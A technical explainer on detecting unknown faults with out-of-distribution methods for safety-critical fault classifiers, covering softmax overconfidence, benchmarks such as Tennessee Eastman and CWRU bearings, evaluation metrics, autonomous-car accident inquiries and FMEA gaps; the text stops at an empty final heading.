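# Detecting unknown faults: out-of-distribution detection for safety-critical fault classifiers

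## Fault classifiers and the assumption that every fault is known

A fault classifier uses a machine's sensor signals to identify its health state, which is either normal or one of several fault modes, such as a leak or a cracked bearing race. Engineers train it on recordings whose health state they already know. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising an input unlike anything in those recordings, so that the classifier can label it "unknown" instead of misclassifying it. This matters most in safety-critical equipment, where faults are rare, examples are few and a wrong diagnosis can cause serious harm.

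### From a vibration to a fault name

A rolling bearing supports a turning shaft on balls that run between two rings, in grooves called the inner and outer races. When a ball rolls over a pit in a race, it causes a small impact, and the impacts repeat at a rate that depends on the shaft speed and the bearing's geometry. An accelerometer detects the resulting vibration through the housing. In *Diagnostics for Mechanical Systems with Unknown Fault Modes*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a classifier on recordings of such vibration, and most of its steps are typical of the field.

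The accelerometer takes 12,000 readings a second. The program cuts the stream into windows of 0.042 seconds, each with about 504 readings. At 1,750 revolutions per minute, the shaft makes a little more than one turn in each window. A wavelet transform turns each window into a picture of the vibration's strength at each frequency and moment. A neural network (here ResNet-18, a standard design for image recognition) reduces the picture to a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until its last layer can distinguish the feature vectors of windows from different health states.

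That last layer computes one raw number, a logit, for each health state in the training data. The softmax function then converts the logits o₁ to oₖ into probabilities:

p_c = exp(o_c) / [exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(oₖ)]

The classifier reports the state with the largest probability. Song and colleagues trained their classifier on five states: a healthy bearing, a small pit in a ball, a large pit in a ball, a pit in the inner race and a pit in the outer race. Suppose a window produces the logits 1, 0.5, 0, 6 and 2, in that order. Their exponentials add up to about 416, and the inner-race term is about 403, so the classifier reports an inner-race fault with a probability of 97%.

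If a bearing has a fault outside the five, the probabilities still add up to 1, and one of the five known faults still gets the highest probability. One of the faults that Song and colleagues kept out of training was a larger pit at another position in the outer race. When they trained the network without their proposed method, a plot of the feature vectors showed that this fault overlapped heavily with the inner-race fault. Confusing the two matters little on a small motor, because a mechanic replaces the whole bearing whichever race has the pit. Confusing faults can matter more in a chemical plant, where a sticking cooling-water valve and a change in cooling-water temperature can both disturb the reactor, but only the first requires work on the valve.

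### The closed-set assumption and the open-set task

Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, state the problem formally. Each training sample is a window x of V measured variables over T time steps (for the bearing, V = 1 and T = 504) with a label y from the list

Y_train = {Y₁, …, Yₖ},

which holds the normal state and k − 1 known faults. A closed-set classifier rests on the assumption that every label it will meet in operation is already on this list, Y_test ⊆ Y_train. In the open-set task the list grows:

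Y_test = {Y₁, …, Yₖ, Yₖ₊₁, …, Yₖ₊ᵤ}.

The u extra labels are unknown faults, which have no examples in the training data. An open-set classifier must label each sample from the first k states with its state and label all other samples "unknown". Sorting the unknown faults into kinds is a separate task. The engineer knows k, but u is known only in experiments, where researchers create unknown faults by withholding some of the known ones from training.

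Both papers make simplifying assumptions. Song and colleagues assume that the training data always include the healthy state, that a machine has only one fault at a time, and that this fault never turns into another. Li and colleagues draw their test data from the same operating modes (the legitimate ways of running the plant) as their training data. These assumptions can fail in a working plant, for instance when a second fault occurs alongside the first.

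Song and colleagues list three situations in which the training data will probably miss faults. A newly developed system has not run long enough to fail in all the ways it can. An old system may start operating under new conditions. And safety-critical equipment yields few failure records because its operators work hard to prevent failures. Cost can also leave gaps in the data, even for a form of damage that everyone expects. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) uses data from only two catalysts, one fresh and one aged to the legal emission limit. Every stage of ageing in between would have required another long run on an engine test bench.

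### A new fault and a changed condition

An input can be unfamiliar even though the machine's health has not changed. Raising the load on a test motor from 0 to 3 horsepower slows it from 1,797 to 1,720 revolutions per minute, so a pit in a bearing race causes impacts about 4% less often and the signal changes. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of work mostly on images, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish this kind of change from the appearance of a new class, using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while the set of labels stays the same, as with the motor's load. Under semantic shift, a new label appears, which changes P(Y) and with it P(X), as when a fault mode occurs for the first time.

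In the broad sense, OOD covers both semantic shift, such as a new fault, and changes in operating conditions. Yang and colleagues report that most OOD detection researchers mean only semantic shift, because they expect a good classifier to keep labelling inputs correctly when conditions change. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Yang and colleagues allow for a stricter policy, under which the model declines any input that departs from its training distribution. But if a fault classifier reports "unknown" at every change of load, operators will soon stop reading the alarms, while one that tolerates every change may also miss a new fault.

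The neighbouring terms differ mainly in what the system must do with familiar inputs. Anomaly detection treats all familiar inputs as one group and checks only whether a sample belongs to it. A detector trained only on normal operation will therefore flag a cracked bearing race even if engineers already have a hundred recordings of that fault. In open-set recognition, the system must reject unfamiliar inputs and also identify the known states correctly. OOD detection for a classifier is the same problem, and Yang and colleagues trace the remaining differences largely to custom. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset by class and hold some classes back, while those in OOD detection usually take the unknowns from a second, unrelated dataset. The first custom suits fault diagnosis better because a new fault in a pump resembles the pump's other faults far more than it resembles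 some other machine.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an open-set classifier processes 1,000 windows, 900 from known health states and 100 from an unknown fault, with these results:

| True state | Right known name | Wrong known name | "Unknown" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known health state | 860 | 13 | 27 | 900 |
| Unknown fault | – | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown-fault samples that the classifier labels as a known state, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of samples from known states that it flags as unknown, here 27 of 900, or 3%. The 13 windows in which it mistook one known state for another count toward neither rate. According to Song and colleagues, a false acceptance, like a mix-up between known faults, sends the maintenance crew out with the wrong parts and tools, whereas a false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection.

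Overall accuracy in the table is 920 of 1,000, or 92%, which does not show the 40 misses. Accuracy also depends on the mix of samples. With equal numbers of known and unknown windows, the same classifier would score 78%. Li and colleagues found a similar imbalance between the two errors when they applied six earlier methods to a simulated chemical plant. The average false alarm rates were below 2%, and the average false acceptance rates were above 50%.

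Both rates depend on a threshold. An open-set classifier typically scores how unfamiliar a sample is and labels the sample unknown when the score passes the threshold, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unknown sample scores as more unfamiliar than a random known one. If three known samples score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two unknown ones score 0.3 and 0.9, the unknown sample has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC measures only the ordering of the scores, engineers still have to choose a threshold before using the classifier in a plant.

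Readers who compare papers need to check which class each paper counts as "positive". Song and colleagues count unknown faults as positive, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown samples. Yang and colleagues, describing how researchers evaluate anomaly detectors, count normal samples as positive, so the same phrase means the false acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal samples. Swapping the classes does not change AUROC if the direction of the score is also reversed.

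Abbreviations cause the same trouble. Li and colleagues use FAR for the false acceptance rate. In process monitoring, FAR can also stand for the false alarm rate, which *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines as the percentage of normal samples wrongly detected as faults. A low FAR can therefore mean opposite things in two papers, either few false acceptances or few false alarms.

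### Two common test beds

Much of the evidence on unknown faults comes from two sources. One is the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant. Downs and Vogel (1993) published it in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* for research on process control. In the modelled plant, which has 12 adjustable valves and 41 measurements, gases react to form two liquid products, G and H. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali (2015), in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, attributed the model's strength to its origin in a real process. They also raised the number of built-in disturbances from 20 to 28. The disturbances include sudden steps, random variation, a slow drift in the reaction kinetics and sticking valves. The model has six operating modes, which differ in the ratio of G to H and in the production rate, so researchers can change the running conditions and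 the fault independently.

This benchmark's fault list misleads newcomers by describing faults 16 to 20 as "unknown", which means only that the original description didn't state their causes. A classifier can train on them like any others, and Li and colleagues did so with faults 17 to 19. Bathelt and colleagues have since given the physical variable behind three of the five. Fault 17, for example, varies the heat transfer in the reactor.

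The bearing recordings come from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), which began the experiments to assess a Rockwell monitoring product and then expanded them into a public database. According to its *Bearing Data Center*, staff made artificial faults by electro-discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks. The pits were 0.007 to 0.040 inches across, in the inner race, the outer race or a ball. Staff then ran each bearing in a 2-horsepower motor at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower. Because the vibration depends on where an outer-race pit sits relative to the load, they repeated those tests with the pit at 3, 6 and 12 o'clock (*Apparatus & Procedures*). *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) points out that all the healthy recordings come from a single pair of bearings, which makes it hard to keep training and test data apart.

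### Earlier forms of "none of these"

Classifiers that can withhold an answer predate neural-network diagnosis. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analysed a rule that declines to classify an input when the probability of its most likely class is too low. In the notation of *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012), the rule rejects x if the largest probability P(class | x) is at most 1 − t, for a chosen t. When the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of inputs.

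Chow's rule handles inputs that lie between known classes. Dubuisson and Masson added a second test in 1993 for inputs that lie far from all of them. It rejects x when the overall density of the known classes,

f(x) = Σ P(class i) · f(x | class i),

falls below a threshold. Boatas and colleagues call the first kind of rejection ambiguity rejection and the second distance rejection, and state that ambiguity rejection cannot detect unknown classes.

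For example, suppose two equally common classes have measurements that follow bell curves around 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 2, each class has a probability of 0.5, and Chow's rule rejects the input for any t below 0.5. At x = 10, six standard deviations from the nearer class, that class's probability differs from 1 by only about 10⁻¹⁴, so Chow's rule accepts the input. The density is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ there, compared with 0.05 at x = 2, so a density threshold of 0.01 would reject x = 10. Chow's rule accepts it because class probabilities, including those from softmax, only compare the known classes with each other.

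Nuclear engineers reached the same conclusion from practice. Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1994) subtitled a conference paper "some networks don't know that they don't know". In a journal article the next year, Bartal and colleagues argued that a classifier for a nuclear power plant should label a novel transient, a disturbance unlike those in its training data, as "don't-know". This requires measuring how close new data are to the training set, which multilayer perceptrons, the most popular networks at the time, could not do. They used a probabilistic neural network, which has such a measure, and demonstrated it on simulator data for a reactor at San Onofre in California. Boatas and colleagues used both kinds of rejection for catalytic converters, with separate outputs for "ambiguous" and "unknown", but had not yet measured the false alarm rate on the road.

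Computer-vision researchers began studying this problem in 2013 as open-set recognition. According to Yang and colleagues, the term "OOD detection" followed in 2017, after researchers observed that deep networks confidently classify inputs from classes they were not trained on. The first OOD-detection baseline measured familiarity by the largest softmax probability, the same quantity that Chow had compared with a threshold. Fault-diagnosis researchers have since borrowed from both fields. All six methods that Li and colleagues tested on the chemical plant came from image recognition.

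## Why a closed-set classifier gives confident answers to unknown faults

In the bearing example, the classifier reported an inner-race fault with a probability of 97%. It can report the same probability for a fault that was absent from its training data. This happens partly because of the softmax formula, and partly because of how the logits grow with the input and which features the network learns.

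### What softmax leaves out

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. With three classes, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logits −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities, because adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels:

exp(oₖ + c) / Σ exp(oⱼ + c) = exp(oₖ) / Σ exp(oⱼ)

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus an offset, so it roughly measures the evidence for one class. An input that matches none of the known faults may well produce low logits for all of them, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. Training does not correct this, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class, so it does not depend on the overall level either.

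Multiplying every logit by the same factor changes the softmax probabilities, unlike adding the same constant to each. For example, multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by five raises the largest probability from 0.67 to 0.993. If an unknown fault excites the same features as a known one but five times as strongly, the logits, apart from their offsets, grow about fivefold. The classifier can therefore give a severe unknown fault a higher probability of belonging to a known class than it gives a mild fault that does belong to that class.

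### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this growth has no limit for a large family of networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The family includes most standard image-recognition designs, including ResNets.

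The proof starts from the fact that such a network is linear in pieces. Once it is settled which units are passing their input on and which are giving zero, all the layers collapse into a single formula for the logits,

f(x) = Vx + a,

where V has one row of weights for each class and a holds the offsets. Each pattern of active units applies in one region of the input space. The regions are convex, with flat sides, and there are finitely many of them.

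Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The line cannot return to a convex region that it has left, and the regions are finite in number, so beyond some distance it stays in one region for good. From there on, the logits are α(Vx) + a, and the gaps between them grow in proportion to α. If vₖ is the row of the class whose logit grows fastest, the probability of that class is

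pₖ = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(α(vⱼ − vₖ)·x + aⱼ − aₖ)],

with the sum running over all other classes j. Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so pₖ tends to 1.

Suppose that along one such line the logits of three classes are 0.3α, 0.1α + 1 and −0.2α. At α = 1, the second class leads with a probability of 0.58. At α = 10, the first class leads with 0.73, and at α = 50 its probability reaches 0.9999, even though the input does not resemble the first class any more closely than before.

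The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear, with no two classes having identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes tie. The inputs must also be able to grow without bound, so the theorem does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

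Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images and found the smallest factor at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour pictures. When the scaled images were clipped to the valid range of pixel values, each network still classified at least 98.7% of them with more than 95% confidence.

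Plant measurements come closer than images to the theorem's assumption that inputs can grow without limit. Engineers usually standardise each measurement, expressing it as a number of standard deviations from its training average, and a lost feed can push some measurements many standard deviations away. The sensor's range eventually limits these values, but a network may reach near-certainty well before that limit. Rescaling every vibration window to the same overall strength would bound the inputs, but it also discards information about fault severity.

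Adjusting the probabilities after training does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T. With T = 2, the classifier still reaches the same confidence, but about twice as far from the training data. Chow's rule, which rejects an input when its largest probability is below a threshold, also fails on these inputs because their largest probability is high.

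Radial basis function networks behave differently. They compute each logit from the distances between the input and the training points x₁ to x_N:

fₖ(x) = Σ wₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Far from all training points, every term approaches zero, so all logits do too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also derived the distance beyond which every probability stays within a chosen margin of 1/K. For example, take five classes, γ = 1 and weights whose absolute differences between any two classes add up to at most 10. Every class then has a probability between 19% and 21% when the nearest training point is at least 2.31 units away.

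Distance from the training data explains only some of the confident errors, because many unknown inputs lie close to that data. Hein and colleagues' digit network had an average confidence of 0.46 on noise, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.82 on handwritten letters. Confidence was highest on the letters, which most resemble digits, and a new pump fault likewise resembles known faults more than noise does.

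### Features that separate only the known classes

Training optimizes a network only to separate its known classes, so it may not learn features that would reveal a new one. Suppose a bearing classifier is trained on two classes, healthy bearings and bearings with a pit in the inner race. It can separate them by detecting sharp impacts. A pit in the outer race also causes impacts, but at a different rate. A network that has learned only to detect impacts will report an inner-race fault with high confidence, because its feature vector omits the impact rate even though the vibration signal contains it.

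Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training data in each direction. This score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Cats and dogs look different enough to separate, but training the network to tell cats from vehicles did not require it to represent the difference.

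Li, Lu and colleagues built what they call an oracle to find out how much of the error a better score could remove. They took networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and collected feature vectors from both known and unknown images. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups and tested it on held-out images. No real detector has the advantage of training on the unknown images. On the hardest set of unknown images, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect, even with features from the largest network, which had been trained on internet-scale image data.

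Li, Lu and colleagues go slightly too far in calling this remainder irreducible for any method that works on the features. Their oracle is linear, and a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining images. The real detectors did worse than the oracle, in large part because most directions in the feature space carry no information about a given unknown class and only add noise to the distance. When the researchers kept the most useful directions for one set of unknowns, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those directions made detection of the other sets worse, so an engineer who doesn't know what the next fault will look like can't choose them in advance.

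### Doubt about the label and doubt about membership

A classifier's probabilities express doubt about which known class an input belongs to. Whether the input belongs to any known class is a separate matter, and Li, Lu and colleagues argue that scores based on logits confuse the two. For the bearing, the relation is

P(inner race | x) = P(inner race | x, state is known) × P(state is known | x).

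Softmax estimates the probability of each fault assuming that the true state is on the classifier's list of known states. If it assigns 0.97 to an inner-race fault, but the chance that the state is on the list is 0.1, the probability of an inner-race fault is only 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.097. The classifier still reports 97% because it wasn't trained to estimate the chance that the state is on the list.

Either kind of doubt can occur without the other. A familiar input may have an uncertain label, like a vibration that lies halfway between two known faults. In ImageNet, many photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any single label is appropriate. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared these photographs with images from unknown classes, scores based on logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An alarm based on such scores will often flag familiar but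 ambiguous inputs.

A fault classifier is dangerous when it is as confident about an unknown fault as about a known one. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs had almost the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could reliably separate the two.

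They also measured how common such errors are across 14 networks and three sets of unknown images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the known images, which gives a 5% false alarm rate. With the largest softmax probability as the score, an average of 66.5% of the unknown images were also accepted. The average was above 60% for three other scores too. Two of these use the raw logits, which keep the overall level that softmax discards, so restoring that level is evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

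Larger networks did better. On the hardest set of unknowns, using the largest softmax probability gave a false acceptance rate of 77% with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest network. Fault classifiers seldom have such broad training, since most learn from recordings of one machine or plant. More recordings of the same faults might not help either. In a test with three classes, Li, Lu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the weights of the network's last layer, which many researchers use to detect unfamiliar inputs. As they added training data, this uncertainty shrank and detection became worse. Training the network on some unknown examples, or adding an "unknown" class, helped mainly when later unknowns resembled those examples.

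### Unknown faults in a simulated chemical plant

These experiments used images, but the same weakness appears in process data. In *Generalized Out-of-distribution Fault Diagnosis (GOOFD) via Internal Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the Tennessee Eastman process, with normal operation and faults 1, 2, 4 and 5 as the known states. They then tested the classifiers on four other faults, one at a time, as the unknown. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs for the softmax probability and for their proposed method.

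| Unknown fault | What happens in the plant | Softmax | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Loss of feed A | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| 7 | Pressure loss in the supply of feed C | 0.858 | 1.000 |
| 13 | Slow drift in the reaction kinetics | 0.718 | 0.926 |
| 14 | Sticking valve for the reactor's cooling water | 0.567 | 0.888 |

In the same study, a basic statistical monitor built only from normal-operation data flagged at least 95% of the samples of each of the four faults. The measurements therefore contained clear signs that something was wrong, but the softmax probabilities did not reflect them.

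The most striking case is Fault 6, the loss of a feed. Its AUROC of 0.305 is well below chance, which means the classifier was usually more confident about the unknown fault than about the states it had been trained on. Wang and colleagues did not investigate why, but the result fits the effect of scale. Losing a feed drives measurements far from their normal values, and confidence can grow with that distance. Two other scores based on softmax probabilities also fell below chance on this fault, at 0.363 and 0.251.

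For fault 14, a more likely explanation is that the classifier lacks suitable features. Fault 14 is a sticking valve, and fault 4, one of the known states, is a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Both disturb the reactor's cooling, so features that distinguish fault 4 from the other known states may also respond to fault 14.

The proposed method uses a separate model to decide whether a sample belongs to a known class. The model removes two neighbouring values from the sample's list of measurements. One network encodes this pair, and another encodes the rest of the list. Training makes the two codes similar when the pair came from the gap and dissimilar when it came from elsewhere in the same sample. The networks learn how the measurements normally relate to each other, without using the fault labels. A sample whose measurements relate differently produces a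 large error at many positions.

Wang and colleagues add up these errors and compute the Mahalanobis distance between the total and the totals of the training samples. If the distance is greater than that of 98% of the training samples, the system labels the sample "unknown". Otherwise, an ordinary softmax classifier classifies the state.

The gains on faults 6 and 7 are large and consistent, but those on faults 13 and 14 are less certain. In a separate comparison of distance measures, the same method with the same distance scored 0.911 and 0.803 on these two faults, compared with 0.926 and 0.888 in the main results. The researchers chose the 98% threshold because it worked best among several values they tried on the same four faults. This does not affect AUROC, but it inflates the reported F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms. F1 is also a poor guide here because softmax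 scored 0.815 on fault 6 and 0.835 on fault 13, even though its AUROC values were 0.305 and 0.718.

A second test used measurements from a real facility at Cranfield University in which air, water and oil flow through pipes together. With the softmax probability as the score, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 for three unknown faults and 0.398 for a fourth. The proposed method scored at least 0.96 on all four. A softmax score can look adequate on several withheld faults and still do worse than chance on another. The high false acceptance rates that Li, Atoui and Li found in 2025 suggest that newer methods still have this weakness.

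### Two accidents with automated cars

Published accident inquiries rarely describe a classifier's moment-by-moment output, but two inquiries into automated cars do. In both cases, the software had to assign an event to a category, and that category determined what the car did next, although neither case concerned a machine fault.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The "other" class made the software an open-set classifier, at least in form.

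The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, but never to pedestrian. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. It treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also discarded her previous positions each time the label changed, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

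A fixed list of classes explains part of this. A person walking beside a bicycle has features of two classes, but the software could assign only one label at a time, each with its own predicted path. "Pedestrian" was on the list, however, so this was not strictly an unknown class. The NTSB attributes the software's failure to assign that label to a design that did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software also labeled the object "unknown" several times, but this did not help because it predicted that objects with that label would stay where they were.

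Other causes had nothing to do with classification. After predicting the collision, the software delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The operator was watching a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force.

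Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. That version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Because the new version contained many changes, the simulation does not show how much each contributed.

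The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped. The taxi then dragged her forward underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise (2024) filed the report of an outside inquiry with California's utilities regulator, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

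Exponent concluded that the root cause of the second movement was that the software misclassified the impact. The software classified it as a side collision, which Cruise's own summary contrasts with a frontal one. This classification made the car try to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software rejected its position as a stopping place.

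An inaccurate record of the woman's position contributed to the second movement by leading the software to identify the wrong type of collision. The correct type was available, so the software confused one known category with another, as when a classifier mistakes one known bearing fault for another. The software had classified the woman as a pedestrian until shortly after the first car hit her, and its labels then became intermittent. According to Exponent, these gaps did not contribute to the second movement, because the software responded in the same way to a collision with any object other than a vehicle.

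The fixed categories mattered because once the software had settled on a side collision, it acted on that conclusion even though other evidence did not fit. A side camera showed the woman's legs, which the software briefly detected but did not classify or track. The car finally stopped because the software detected that one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which it could do without identifying the cause. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved again.

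## Listing the unknowns and checking that they can be detected

Engineers can list in advance many of the faults that a classifier's classes leave out. They usually start from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists the ways each part of a system can fail and the effects of each failure. For a pump, it might include a worn impeller, a leaking seal, a blocked inlet and a cracked bearing race. If the training data cover only the blocked inlet and the cracked bearing race, the classifier will mislabel the other two faults, even though the engineers know about them.

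### Why the analysis is incomplete

An FMEA also has gaps. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) defines it as a process that postulates "all known and reasonable failure modes", so it omits any that nobody knew of or thought reasonable. The fire broke out in a lithium-ion battery on a parked Boeing 787 in Boston on 7 January 2013. One of the battery's eight cells short-circuited internally and overheated, and then the other seven overheated too.

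Boeing's safety assessment included internal short circuits only as a cause of venting without fire. The only known failure that could lead to fire was overcharging, and Boeing designed its fire protection around that. It estimated that cells would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. A second 787 battery vented nine days after the first, when the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the expected number of events in that many hours was about 0.005.

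The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. The belief that a short circuit would stay within one cell rested partly on a single test in 2006, in which the manufacturer drove a nail into a cell of a pre-production battery. Unlike the batteries in the aircraft, that battery was not grounded, and Japan's transport safety board (JTSB) later concluded that this was very likely why the overheating had not spread. An FMEA can therefore list the right fault but describe it wrongly. A classifier trained on recordings from the nail test would have learned only the mild form of the fault.

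A second method of analysis can fill some of the gaps. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared FMEA with two other methods on safety-critical software. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its causes, and STPA looks for unsafe control actions even where no part has failed. On average, participants who used STPA were 12% more effective than those who used FMEA but took 22 minutes longer, and 21% more effective than those who used fault trees but took 28 minutes longer. These averages do not show whether the methods missed the same hazards, which matters most to a team deciding whether to use two of them.

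### Six kinds of unknown

The gaps in a class list differ in kind, and "unknown" is not always the right answer. Each kind breaks an assumption that engineers may have built into the diagnosis system without noticing. Jung and Krysander (2024), in *Assumption-based Design of Hybrid Diagnosis Systems*, describe five such assumptions:

- Closed world: the system's list contains every possible fault mode.
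- Single fault: at most one fault is present at a time.
- Limited manifestation: each fault shows itself in a limited number of ways, so training data can represent it.
- Strong discriminability: no observation fits two different health states.
- Exoneration: no fault produces observations that also fit the normal state, so missed detections are negligible.

An ordinary softmax classifier relies on the closed-world assumption because it always picks a label from its list, and on strong discriminability because it picks only one. If its training data contain only single faults, it also relies on the single-fault assumption. In their chemical-plant study, Li and colleagues add a sixth assumption, that the plant will run only in operating modes that the training data cover.

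| Kind of unknown | Example | Right answer | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fault mode | Worn impeller, when the list has only bearing faults | "Unknown" | Closed world |
| Two known faults together | Pits in both the inner and the outer race | Both names, or else "unknown" | Single fault |
| Known fault at an unseen severity | Larger leak than any in training | The fault's name | Limited manifestation; for very small faults, exoneration |
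| Sensor fault | Pressure sensor that reads too high | The sensor's name, or else "unknown" | Closed world, if the list has only machine faults |
| New unit of the same machine | Replacement motor of the same model | The true health state | Limited manifestation |
| New operating mode | Production rate absent from training | The true health state, or else a notice of a new condition | All operating modes known |

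Combined faults are hard to cover with recordings because even twenty known faults form 190 pairs, before counting differences in severity. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) treats combinations as unknowns. Its classifier trains on normal bearings and bearings with an inner-race or outer-race fault, and must reject bearings with a combined fault. In *Combining model-based diagnosis and data-driven anomaly classifiers for fault isolation*, Jung, Ng and colleagues (2018) built a system that can name several simultaneous faults after training only on single ones. It uses residuals, the differences between measured signals and the predictions of a physical model.

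One fault can also hide another. Jung and Krysander use the example of a lamp controlled by a switch. If the lamp is broken, it stays dark at every switch setting, whether or not the switch is stuck closed. Someone who sees only the switch setting and the lamp therefore cannot discover the stuck switch until they replace the lamp.

Whether a fault is new or only more severe depends on how engineers define the classes. The 2026 bearing study's table for the Case Western Reserve recordings lists ten classes, one for the normal state and one for each combination of three pit sizes (0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches) and three locations. A 0.028-inch pit in the inner race is therefore a new fault, but it would be a known fault at a new severity if the classes were defined by location alone. If the crew would replace the bearing either way, listing only locations is enough and avoids needless "unknown"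 answers.

Fault severity is central to an engine benchmark that Jung, Frisk and colleagues (2025) present in *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data*. They ran a four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench with a leak in the intake manifold or a fault in one of three sensors. A faulty sensor reads y = (1 + f)x, where x is the true value and f is a constant between −20% and +15%. In the training data, faults make the manifold's pressure sensor read only too low and the air-flow sensor only too high. The test data include errors in the other direction, and the diagnosis system should still identify the faulty sensor.

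Very small faults can go unnoticed. Jung, Frisk and Krysander (2016) explain in *A combined diagnosis system design using model-based and data-driven methods* that engineers set the thresholds on residuals high to keep false alarms rare. A small fault may then push only some of the residuals that respond to it over their thresholds. A program that treats every residual below its threshold as evidence against the fault will rule out the true diagnosis.

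A faulty sensor can disturb healthy parts of a machine. An engine's controller acts on the readings it receives, so a false pressure reading can change how the engine runs and therefore what other sensors measure. In *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Analysis and Open-Set Classification of Time-Series Data*, Lundgren and Jung (2020) found from earlier engine test bench data that a fault in the manifold's pressure sensor had a similar effect to another fault in the same part of the engine. They recommend reporting every fault that could explain the data, instead of only the most likely one.

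A new unit or operating mode is not a fault, but its readings may lie further from the training data than those of a real fault. Distance alone cannot separate the two cases, and methods that separate them also need information about how the machine is running.

### When no rule can work

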